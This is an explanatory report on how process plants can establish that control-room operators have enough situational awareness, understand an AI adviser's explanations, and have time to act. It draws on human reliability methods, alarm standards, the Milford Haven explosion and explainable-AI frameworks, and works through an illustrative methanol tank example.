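# Establishing that process operators know enough, and understand an AI system's explanations, in the time they have

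## The operator, the process and the AI adviser

A process operator supervises a physical process, such as oil refining or power generation, and can act on it, usually from a control room. Automatic equipment does most of the moment-to-moment work. In some plants the operator now also has an AI adviser, a system that recommends actions but leaves the operator to carry them out. The adviser may also explain why it recommends an action, what the action should do and what the alternatives are.

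Leaving the last step to an operator protects the plant only if the operator can tell good advice from bad and can cope when the AI has no useful advice. Before a plant relies on this arrangement, someone has to establish that its operators know enough about the process, and understand the AI's explanations well enough, to act in time.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this way of running a plant supervisory control. Each automatic controller controls one quantity, such as the pressure in a vessel. A sensor measures the pressure, and the controller repeatedly compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. A large plant can have hundreds of these control loops, and a central computer system displays their readings on the operator's screens.

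The operator works outside the loops, choosing set points, watching the readings, finding the cause when they go wrong, and intervening. Intervening may mean changing a set point, switching a controller to manual and positioning the valve by hand, or bringing the plant to a safe state, such as shutdown, in which it can remain without harm.

Designers like being able to automate whatever they can specify in advance and leave the rest to a person. This gives that person an odd sort of job, with long stretches when nothing needs doing and rare episodes when a great deal depends on a quick, correct diagnosis.

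### Situational awareness

In such an episode, the operator needs situational awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988, divides it into three levels. To illustrate them, suppose that a reactor gives off heat and cooling water carries it away.

- Perception: the operator sees that the flow of cooling water has dropped and that the reactor temperature has begun to climb.
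- Comprehension: the operator puts the two readings together and recognises that the reactor is producing heat faster than the water removes it. A faulty flow meter would not explain the rising temperature.
- Projection: the operator foresees that the temperature will pass its safe limit within minutes if the feed to the reactor stays as it is.

Each level depends on the one before, and an operator can reach one level without reaching the next. For example, an operator may read every number on the screen correctly and still not know that the plant is in trouble.

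Critics have found that people use the concept circularly. An investigator infers from a bad response that the operator had lost awareness, then explains the bad response by that loss. The criticism is fair for many accident explanations, and it means that evidence of awareness has to come from something other than how the episode turned out. An operator can also save a plant by luck, or by following good advice without knowing what was wrong.

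### Why automation can leave operators less ready

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These include the hardest job in the plant, taking over when the automation fails, and the automation erodes the skills that job requires.

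An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring can become a novice again. That operator then takes over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

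Operators also work from a mental picture of the plant's current state. According to Bainbridge, this picture consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions that the operator has already made and expects to need. It takes time to build, so operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator whom an alarm has just pulled away from passive monitoring has had no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

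More diligent monitoring will not solve this. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

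Bainbridge also had doubts about computers that give advice. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who can generate the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. In one study the paper mentions, the whole system performed worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge concluded that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. Much of modern AI does not meet that condition, and explanations are an attempt to make up for this.

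*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument without an experiment of its own, and some of its support is thin, since the study of computer aid it cites was a symposium talk. Later experiments support its central worry, now called the out-of-the-loop problem. When an expert system that had automated a navigation task failed, poor situational awareness went together with slower decisions. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber examined intermediate levels of automation as a possible remedy. These levels share a task between person and computer so that the person stays involved. An AI adviser is nominally one of these arrangements because the operator still decides and acts, but in practice that depends on whether the operator really makes the decision or merely carries out whatever appears on the screen.

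### AI advisers in plants in 2026

Much of the AI now arriving in plants searches documents rather than advising on the process. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that nearly all of the 94 US nuclear reactors had received an offer that year to integrate AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. But the products are language models from two companies, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, and the magazine said they "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

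Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) helps staff navigate very large collections of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that plants piloted the company's assistants for six months before the general release in August. A Chinese account of the IEEE Spectrum report, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), adds that the company started from 53 million pages of public records held by the US nuclear regulator. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in either the short or the long term. An assistant of this kind can find the procedure for a failed valve, but it cannot recommend where to set the valve now because it works from records, not live readings.

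Systems that do advise on live process data are easier to find in chemicals and refining. In November 2026 Evonik, a German chemicals company, described COMPAS, which is in use at its Marl and Antwerp sites. Its developers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. COMPAS reads current process data and within seconds recommends an efficient way to run the plant, and the operator makes the final decision. In the first applications, the steam needed per unit of product fell by about 6%. But COMPAS advises on efficiency, so a poor recommendation mostly wastes energy, and the operator can usually take time to consider it.

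Advice about trouble is a harder case. Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas in which an AI assistant forecast five potential events in a coking unit, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. That is a valuable head start, but five events are few, and Honeywell didn't report how many events the assistant missed or how many of its warnings were false. Both numbers affect how far an operator should trust the next warning. In September 2026 the company ControlRooms launched a set of AI agents with a similar purpose. In its announcement, published by Chemical Online as *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company promises that they will detect anomalies across thousands of instruments before conventional alarms go off.

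Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois has developed PRO-AID, a tool that monitors a nuclear plant in real time and uses language models to alert staff and explain what seems wrong, according to Human Progress' *Nuclear power is back and now AI can help manage the reactors*. In remarks that appear in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, Richard Vilim, a senior engineer at the laboratory, suggested that a plant that hands lower-level tasks to a machine need not replace everyone who retires.

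Some suppliers already want AI to do more than advise operators. In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, which makes automated decisions as well as recommendations and has been demonstrated live at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports that the company expects operators to take on a wider scope, and less experienced ones to run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Bainbridge's argument counts against this expectation. The software may hold the veteran's knowledge, but operators do not acquire it by watching the software work, and they will need it when the software fails.

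The published figures for these systems measure steam saved and warning time gained, but not what the operators knew or whether they understood the advice.

### A methanol tank that loses its nitrogen

A small example helps show what there is to find out. It simplifies two emergencies from *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), which tested an AI adviser on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Any figures in the example are illustrative.

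The methanol sits in a tank. Its vapour forms a flammable mixture with air, so the plant keeps air out by filling the space above the liquid with nitrogen, an inert gas, at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. A pump draws methanol from the bottom to feed the plant. As the liquid level falls, the space above it grows, so nitrogen has to come in at about the same rate, by volume, as liquid goes out to hold the pressure steady. Normally an automatic controller adjusts a nitrogen valve to do this.

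Then the nitrogen flow fails and the pump keeps running. The remaining gas expands to fill the growing space, and its pressure drops. Once the pressure inside is lower than the pressure outside, air may enter the tank and form a flammable mixture with the vapour, which a spark can ignite. This takes minutes rather than seconds, so a person can take part in the response.

The adviser detects the fault and recommends that the operator set the nitrogen valve by hand to a particular opening. In Abbas and colleagues' system, one model locates the fault and selects the procedure, and a second model, which learned by trial and error, calculates the exact setting. The operator sees the exact setting only if it lies within a range that the first model supports. Otherwise the screen shows only the range.

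The operator can also slow the pump or stop it. Slowing it makes the pressure fall more slowly but gives the plant less feed. Stopping it ends the draw on the tank but interrupts production.

The right choice depends on why the nitrogen stopped. If the automatic controller has failed but there is still nitrogen behind the valve, the operator can solve the problem by setting the valve by hand. If the nitrogen source has failed, almost nothing will flow even with the valve wide open. The operator then needs to start the backup supply, which starts slowly in the simulator, and slow the pump in the meantime. The falling tank pressure looks much the same in both cases. A source that weakens gradually is worse, because the controller keeps opening the valve to compensate, so the tank pressure looks normal until the valve is fully open. This illustrates Bainbridge's point that automatic control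 can camouflage a failure.

### Three claims to establish

Anyone who proposes to rely on this operator and this adviser has three claims to establish:

1. The operator has enough situational awareness to run the process safely.
2. The operator understands the explanations of the possible actions. Understanding here means being able to use an explanation correctly: to predict what the adviser will recommend and what the action will do, and to notice when the advice is wrong.
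3. There is time for both. The time required to notice, diagnose, read and check the advice, decide and act must fit within the time available, which runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment at which a complete action still prevents harm.

Evidence for one of these should not stand in for evidence for the others, as an example from the tank shows. Suppose an operator knows that the controller has failed, the nitrogen source is healthy and the pressure is falling. The adviser has calculated its valve setting for the present pump speed, but the operator has not understood this from the explanation. To be safe, the operator opens the valve as advised and also slows the pump. More nitrogen now comes in than the departing liquid makes room for, and the pressure rises too high. The operator's misunderstanding caused this, even though their awareness of the situation was good.

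Another operator fully understands the explanation, including its assumption that there is nitrogen behind the valve, but has not looked at the supply pressure and does not know that the source is dead. The explanation gives the assumption but not the actual state of the plant, and the operator needs both to catch the error.

Both operators might do very well in an unhurried interview after the exercise, with the screens frozen and the explanation in front of them, but that would not show whether they could have done the same thinking while the pressure was falling. A quick response would not show this either, because an operator who accepts the recommendation the moment it appears will finish with time to spare even if no nitrogen comes through the valve.

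## Working out how much time the operator has

The claim about time is the easiest of the three to quantify. Nuclear engineers have long experience of doing this, because anyone who analyses a reactor's safety has to decide which actions to leave to people. Their methods belong to human reliability analysis, the part of risk assessment that estimates how often people will fail at a task.

### The timeline

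The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes the basic method in NUREG-1921 (2012), its guidelines on how operators respond to fires in nuclear plants. The analyst starts a clock when the event begins and estimates four durations:

- The system time window runs from the start of the event until the action no longer does any good.
- The delay runs from the start until the operator has a cue to act, such as an alarm.
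- Cognition time covers detecting the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do.
- Execution time covers carrying out the decision, including any walk to the equipment.

The time available is the window minus the delay, and the time required is cognition time plus execution time. If an action requires more time than is available, the analyst assumes that it fails, however skilled the operators are.

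The figures in this timeline for the methanol tank are illustrative. The nitrogen fails at time zero, and 720 seconds later the pressure inside the tank has dropped to atmospheric and air can start to enter. The low-pressure alarm sounds at 120 seconds, which leaves the operator 600 seconds. The time required is 360 seconds: 180 to notice the alarm and diagnose the fault, 60 to read and check the adviser's explanation, and 120 to set the valve and see that the pressure has stopped falling.

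The NRC ends the delay when an operator acknowledges the alarm, whereas the tank example ends it when the alarm sounds and counts the time taken to notice it as part of the diagnosis. Either method works as long as the time taken to notice the alarm is included. Nobody counts that time if an engineer calculates the delay up to the alarm and a trainer then times operators who are already looking at the right screen.

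An AI adviser can change several of these durations. It may shorten the delay by detecting the fault before the alarm does, and it may speed up the diagnosis. But its explanation takes time to read and check, which adds to cognition time.

The NRC measures how comfortably the response fits with the time margin:

time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required

For the tank, the margin is (600 − 360) ÷ 360, or 67%, so the response could take two-thirds longer than expected and still finish in time. The NRC wants a margin because crews differ in speed and a plant cannot fully simulate the conditions of a real fire.

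### The chance of running out of time

A margin of 67% may be generous or thin, depending on how much the two times vary. The NRC deals with this in IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method that it published as NUREG-2256 (2022). The analyst describes each time by a probability distribution instead of a single number, then calculates the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

P = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

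Here g(t) is the probability density of the time available, and 1 − F(t) is the chance that the operator needs longer than t. The integral averages that chance over every possible value of the time available, weighted by how likely each value is.

If both times follow normal distributions and vary independently, the integral reduces to

P = 1 − Φ[(a − r) ÷ √(s² + u²)]

where a and r are the average times available and required, s and u are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate. Suppose that the tank operator's time required is 360 seconds with a standard deviation of 120, and the time available is 600 seconds with a standard deviation of 60. The averages are 240 seconds apart and the combined spread is about 134 seconds. The gap is 1.79 times the spread, which gives a 3.7% chance of running out of time.

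Suppose the designers write a fuller explanation that takes another minute to read and check, and later improve the fault detection so that the warning comes a minute sooner.

| Illustrative case | Time available | Time required | Time margin | Chance of running out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 600 s | 360 s | 67% | 3.7% |
| Explanation takes a minute longer | 600 s | 420 s | 43% | 9.0% |
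| Longer explanation, and warning a minute earlier | 660 s | 420 s | 57% | 3.7% |

The extra minute of reading adds a sixth to the time required and more than doubles the chance of failure. The earlier warning cancels the increase in the chance of failure, but the margin stays below its original value. This is because the margin is a ratio, while the chance of failure depends on the gap in seconds compared with the spread.

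The cancellation is exact only if the longer task is no more variable than the shorter one. If the spread of the time required grew in proportion, from 120 to 140 seconds, the last figure would be nearly 6%. The earlier warning also helps only if operators act on it. If they have learned to wait for the conventional alarm before taking the adviser seriously, the time they have still starts at the alarm.

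### How much crews vary

Older methods used a time-reliability curve, which plots the chance that a crew has not yet responded against elapsed time. In the human cognitive reliability (HCR) model, for example, the analyst estimates the median response time and chooses a curve according to the type of behaviour the task demands. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared the model's predictions with timings from a full-scale nuclear simulator. The comparison supported the basic framework, but the results depended heavily on the analyst's choice of behaviour type, and it raised doubts about the model's methods for estimating the median. IDHEAS-ECA still requires an estimate of the median, along with the spread of response times.

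Most crews finish close to the typical time, but a few take far longer. The NRC therefore recommends modeling the time required with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side, even though a normal distribution makes the arithmetic easier. The NRC has too little information to recommend a distribution for the time available, so it suggests trying several.

The choice of distribution can greatly change the estimated chance of running out of time. In a worked example in NUREG-2256, the median crew needs 20 minutes and the median time available is 30. With lognormal distributions for both, the chance of running out of time is 0.29%. With a Weibull distribution for the time available that has the same median and 95th percentile, the chance is 2.5%, because very short times are more likely.

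The spread matters even more, but the evidence on it is inconsistent. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory analysed response times from simulator experiments run by the US power industry's research institute. They proposed a standard spread for control-room actions in which the 95th-percentile time is about 1.6 times the median, nearly the same ratio as in the tank example. But Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that the ratio in those experiments could reach six. In a preliminary analysis that added data from a Norwegian simulator, the uncertainty was largest for actions that took less than about 20 minutes. For longer actions, a ratio of two looked like a reasonable upper bound. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024) describes response times that differ between crews by a factor of ten.

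The tank response is a short action with a median of 360 seconds. If the time available is fixed at 600 seconds and response times follow a lognormal distribution, the chance of failure is about 3% with a ratio of 1.6, 11% with a ratio of two, and 32% with a ratio of six. Six is probably too pessimistic here, because the recorded times include crews that made a mistake and recovered, and IDHEAS-ECA counts such mistakes separately. Even so, a plant that borrows a standard spread could get a failure estimate several times too high or too low.

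The 3.7% is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how often operators will fail. To use it as a prediction, the plant would have to measure the spread with its own operators on its own scenarios.

### Estimating each duration

The window comes from the physics of the process. Engineers usually simulate the plant with nobody intervening and note when the critical quantity crosses its limit. For a simple vessel they can do it by hand. Suppose the space above the methanol holds 40 cubic metres of nitrogen at 5% above atmospheric pressure. At constant temperature the gas can expand by 5%, or 2 cubic metres, before it is down to atmospheric pressure. A pump that draws 10 cubic metres of liquid an hour makes that much room in 12 minutes, which is the 720 seconds of the example. (Some methanol evaporates into the space and slows the fall a little.)

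The same calculation shows why one run is not enough. If the tank is fuller and the gas space is only 20 cubic metres, the pressure rises twice as fast. The alarm sounds at 60 seconds and the pressure reaches the limit at 360, so the operator has 300 seconds for a response that takes 360. The fault, alarm setting and operator are unchanged, but the action that had a 67% margin is now infeasible. The 60-second spread in the example covers only small variations around one starting level, so a plant that runs its tank at very different levels has to do the calculation for the fullest one.

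Operators' actions can also change the time available. If the tank operator halves the pump speed one minute after the alarm, the remaining 540 seconds become 1,080. That early step nearly doubles the time for everything else, provided the adviser then recalculates its valve setting for the new pump speed. Chang notes that standard methods handle this badly, and regards a fixed time available as the solution until better guidance exists. NUREG-2256 warns that using a fixed value underestimates the chance of failure. In the tank example, it would give 2.3% instead of 3.7%.

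Estimates of the time required have to come from operators. According to NUREG-1921, observation in a simulator is the best source for cognition time. For execution, analysts can walk through the task with operators at the real equipment, talk it through with them, or use records of timed training tasks. NUREG-1921 also advises collecting a range of times and planning for the slow end. In its example, the quickest operators align a valve by hand in 15 to 20 minutes and all 65 crews on record finished within 35, so the analyst should use 35 minutes.

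Without records, NUREG-2256 lets the analyst estimate the time from the parts of the task and then expand that estimate into a range. A team might judge that connecting a portable generator takes 30 minutes, then allow 25 for very experienced staff and 40 for less experienced staff. The team also has to estimate what share of crews would finish by each time, because the calculation uses percentiles.

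An AI adviser's explanation needs its own timed trial, because word count and reading speed can only be used to estimate reading time. In the tank example, operators also have to check the nitrogen supply pressure within the 60 seconds, because the advice is useless if the valve has no nitrogen supply. They may have to open another screen to do this. The trial should therefore time operators from when the explanation appears until they have checked it against plant conditions and accepted or rejected it.

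### Why estimates tend to be too short

People tend to underestimate how long work will take. *Biases in Project Estimating* (Glauser, 2025) lists this as optimism bias, a tendency to underestimate time, cost and risk. That source concerns project budgets, and there is little direct evidence about control-room estimates. But there is good reason to expect the same error in control rooms, because the usual ways of estimating leave things out.

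The expert who makes the estimate already knows what the fault is, but an operator at the start of an alarm does not, and may spend a minute on a wrong idea before dropping it. Designers of explanations similarly know what each line on the screen means and which line matters, so they think the screen is quicker to read than it is.

Estimates of the time required may also stop too early. NUREG-2256 specifies that this time should run until the plant reaches the desired condition, and gives the example of cooling a reactor system down and reducing its pressure. Starting the cooldown takes much less time than completing it. In the tank example, if the nitrogen source has failed, pressing the start button for the backup supply takes seconds, but the operator has not solved the problem until the nitrogen flows.

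A walk-through happens on a calm day, with no other alarms and nobody asking for a status report. The operators available to take part may be the more experienced ones. An analyst who asks how long the task "normally" takes gets the typical time, which is a poor guide to how long the slow crews take, and those crews account for most of the failures. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) makes this last point about nuclear practice, where analysts typically reduce walk-throughs, training records and interviews to a single number, which can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions.

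If even an optimistic estimate of how long an action takes exceeds the time available, a plant can rule the action out without a trial. To rely on an action with a modest margin, the plant needs timings from operators who did not know what was coming.

### What the standards require

Standards for alarms and protection systems set conditions that an operator's response must meet before a plant may rely on it. Some of these standards are stricter than others.

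The international alarm standard is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), and its American counterpart is ISA-18.2. Under both, as exida's *Alarm Management* explains, a signal is an alarm only if it tells the operator about an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. IEC 62682 applies this rule to every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system. It also covers each alarm's justification, set point and allowable response time. Akintoye and Harrow, in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, complain that engineers too often give little attention to the expected response time or to the process safety time, which runs from the failure to the hazardous event.

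IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state. Whether the standard covers an operator's response to an alarm depends on how much risk reduction the plant claims for it. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classes an alarm that reduces a risk by a factor of up to ten as a low-integrity function. If the plant claims a factor of more than ten, the alarm and the response are a safety instrumented system and have to meet stricter requirements.

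A factor of ten means that the protection may fail in at most 10% of cases. With the longer explanation and no earlier warning, the tank operator runs out of time in 9.0% of cases, which leaves one percentage point for all other failures combined, including a broken sensor and a wrong diagnosis. With the original figure of 3.7%, about six percentage points remain for those failures.

If the operator is to trip the plant by hand as part of such a system, *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* recommends that the specification record the indication that prompts the action, how long the operator has to act, and the probability of success. It sets the process safety time as the upper limit for acting. That limit is too long if the operator's time is measured from the alarm. The tank's process safety time is 720 seconds, so a response that takes 650 seconds from the alarm would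 be within the limit but still 50 seconds too late.

Nuclear standards are stricter about time. The NRC's *Item B-17* (1978) concerned how long operators should have to act and when a plant needs automatic equipment instead. Some reactors then relied on operators to switch the emergency cooling to a new water source after a pipe break, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), the earlier edition of the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, specified time requirements that an action had to meet before a safety analysis could take credit for it. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also gives methods for validating and tracking those times. Tracking would matter with an AI adviser, since a software update that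 lengthens the explanations changes the time required even if the plant stays the same.

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives a rule of thumb in *Early initiation of safety systems*: a plant's safety systems should keep it within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operator action. The methanol tank is not a nuclear plant, but by that rule ten minutes would be too short to rely on the operator, and the plant would need an automatic safeguard, such as a trip that stops the pump.

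### Milford Haven, 1994

All these calculations assume that the operator can spend the time on the problem. The operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had hours on 24 July 1994 and still ran out of time.

A thunderstorm that morning disturbed the whole refinery, and staff shut down every unit except one. According to Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government summary, a low-level alarm in that unit then led to the closure of several valves. When the level recovered, one of them stayed shut, although the control room display showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in but could not get out, and several columns and vessels overfilled.

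Operators eventually realised that something was wrong and tried to send the excess to the flare, which burns off a refinery's unwanted gas. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that the flare system received more than it could handle. A corroded pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped. The explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million. Few people were on site because it was a Sunday.

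The Health and Safety Executive's 1997 investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, records 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. The two operators had to deal with one every 2.4 seconds on average, which is barely long enough to read an alarm, let alone work out what it means. The report lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process. An overview might have let the operators compare what was entering the unit with what was leaving it, and so doubt the valve reading.

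On the timeline of NUREG-1921, the alarm flood increased the time required but left the time available unchanged. Each alarm took a little of the operators' attention from the diagnosis, and the false valve reading misled them. At the Milford Haven rate, about 25 alarms would arrive during the 60 seconds the tank operator needs for the adviser's explanation. A trial in which the nitrogen alarm is the only one would not show this effect, so at least some timed trials should include the other alarms that the same fault, or a storm, would set off. IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary* recommends that plants limit the total number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor, and document the necessary response to each.

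HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A time budget can help with that decision because it sets a deadline for diagnosis as well as for action. Setting the tank's nitrogen valve takes 120 of the 600 seconds. An operator who has no diagnosis 480 seconds after the alarm can no longer count on setting the valve in time, and should stop the pump.

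## Deciding what the operator must know

A tank operator with ten minutes to act does not have time to read every instrument. Most of what the control system records, such as the methanol's temperature and the pump's running hours, does not affect what the operator should do when the nitrogen fails. What a person needs to know changes with the task and the conditions. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots, rejects the common assumption that the best awareness is knowing everything at all times. The plant therefore needs a list of what the operator must know in each emergency and a way to check that the control room supplies it.

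### From goals to information needs

The established way to list what the operator must know is goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley describes in *Determining SA Requirements*. The analyst starts with the goals the operator must achieve, works out which decisions those goals require, and then identifies the information needed for each decision. The analyst sorts that information into perception, comprehension and projection.

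Ordinary task analysis records what people do. Haffaci (2021) applied the goal-directed method to ship pilots and studied their goals and decisions instead. The tank operator needs only the number and the control to set the nitrogen valve to the recommended opening, but also needs the nitrogen supply pressure to decide whether the valve can solve the problem at all. An analyst who listed only tasks could easily leave the supply pressure out.

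For the tank, the goal is to keep air out without interrupting the feed to the plant more than necessary.

| Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an emergency, and how urgent is it? | Tank pressure and its recent trend | Nitrogen is not replacing the liquid that leaves | Minutes until air can enter |
| Can the valve restore the flow? | Supply pressure, nitrogen flow, measured valve position | The controller has failed, or the source has | Whether opening the valve will stop the fall |
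| Should the pump slow down or stop? | Pump speed, state of the backup supply | The pump sets how fast the pressure falls | Time gained, and when the plant will run short of feed |
| Is the adviser's setting right? | The setting, and the readings behind it | What the setting assumes, and whether that is true now | Tank pressure after the change |

The operator has to see some of this information on the screen and know the rest from training. For example, operators should know before an emergency that a fuller tank loses pressure faster, but they need to see the current supply pressure on the screen. The analyst should mark whether each item belongs on the screen or in training, because missing live data calls for a new display, while missing knowledge calls for a course.

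The list also depends on the equipment and who is using it. In *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions*, van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath treat the awareness a person requires as only a subset of the task's information needs. If the tank had a reliable automatic trip that stopped the pump at low pressure, the operator would need to know that the trip was working, and the exact number of minutes left would matter less.

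The method relies on experts, who may forget to mention things they do without thinking. A second group of experts can catch some omissions. For *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, an early full-scale use of the method, quality assurance specialists at the Atlanta control centre reviewed the requirements. Even a complete list doesn't show how precise the information must be, or whether a particular screen provides it.

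### What the operator must know about the adviser

The last row of the table concerns the adviser as much as the tank. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, apply Endsley's levels to the behaviour of an AI system. In their framework, the user should know what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. For the tank adviser this means:

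- What it is doing: it recommends a particular valve setting, which it has calculated from the present pump speed and certain instrument readings.
- Why: at that setting, nitrogen should come in as fast as the departing liquid makes room for it, provided the source is healthy.
- What it will do next: if the pump slows, it will recommend a smaller opening. If the supply pressure collapses, it will recommend the backup supply.

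The operator in the first section opened the valve as advised and also slowed the pump, not knowing that a slower pump needs a smaller valve opening.

Sanneman and Shah illustrate their framework with a planetary rover. The engineer who looks after its battery needs to know the present charge, the power required to reach the next site, and whether the rover can get there and still do its scientific work. A skilled engineer might calculate the last from the other information, but Sanneman and Shah argue that the system should state such predictions when the calculation is too complex to do by hand or in the time allowed. The system should do the same for a tank operator in the middle of an emergency.

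*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out an older model, which starts from the machine instead of the user and has three levels of information that an AI agent should disclose. The first level covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and the third covers its predictions, including the chance of success and the uncertainty. SAFE-AI moves the agent's goals to the second level, because they help explain its actions, and adds "what if" cases to the third. It also covers details of machine learning, such as which inputs most affect the output.

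A designer can use Chen and colleagues' model to list what the adviser could disclose, then use the goal-directed analysis to select what this operator needs. For the tank, the "what if" cases are the most valuable addition, because the operator controls the pump and may well change its speed. A display that predicts the pressure only at the present pump speed would not have prevented the first operator's mistake.

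Chen and colleagues suggest that operators may not always need all three levels, and that when time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough. That is reasonable if the operator would soon notice the effects of a bad recommendation and those effects would do little harm in the meantime. In the tank example, an operator who skipped the reasons could open the valve onto a dead nitrogen source and find out only when the pressure had failed to recover, up to 120 seconds later. One short line on the screen can state the assumption that the source is working, and the operator can check it before opening the valve.

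Some experimental evidence supports showing predictions. In a study that *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. The simplest version of the robot's display gave only basic information, and successive versions added reasons, then predictions, then uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included predictions than when it stopped at reasons, and they were better at predicting the robot's future state. Adding uncertainty brought no further gain, and workload did not differ between the displays. The improvement in understanding was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores, and the participants did not have to rescue a failing process.

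Neither framework covers in much detail how operators should interpret partial or missing advice. Operators of Abbas and colleagues' system need to know that a range instead of an exact valve setting means its two models disagree. A blank panel is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the plant is healthy, that the software has crashed, or that there is a fault the adviser cannot recognise. The display should at least show whether the adviser is running and how old its data are.

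Operators need to know the process even when they know the AI adviser well. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), online participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with 90 people in each of two phases. Some first saw information about satellite positions, dust storms and the entry angle, while others went straight to the proposed trajectory. Those with the background information made better judgements, both before and after they saw the AI's recommendation, and were better at telling when it was wrong. The participants were not experts and had no time limit, so the study does not show that a plant operator could absorb the extra information in time. But it suggests that the tank pressure and supply pressure belong on the same screen as the recommendation, where the operator will see them before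 accepting it.

### When a display shows enough

Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, ask whether a display gives the operator the information about the machine that the task requires. They describe the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them. The task determines which states the operator has to tell apart, and states whose differences don't matter to the task can look the same. A display is adequate if the operator can always use it, along with knowledge of which controls they have used, to work out the machine's current and next states in as much detail as the task requires.

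A screen that shows only the tank pressure fails this test, because the operator cannot tell a failed controller from a failed nitrogen supply and so cannot predict what opening the valve will do. The plant can correct this by adding the nitrogen supply pressure to the screen. The screen does not have to show which of two identical power supplies is feeding the controller, because the tank behaves the same either way.

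This method suits switches and operating modes. Pressure varies continuously, so it needs different mathematics. Oishi (2014), in *Assessing information availability for user-interfaces of shared control systems under reference tracking*, examined whether displays give adequate information when a person sets a target and automation does the low-level control. Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems*, a group that includes Oishi, turn Endsley's three levels into conditions that a computer can check:

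- Perception is the ability to reconstruct the quantities that matter for the task from what is displayed.
- Comprehension is the ability to understand the displayed values and their rates of change.
- Projection is the ability to reconstruct how fast the task's quantities are changing, and so to predict them.

The user does not have to be able to reconstruct anything else about the system.

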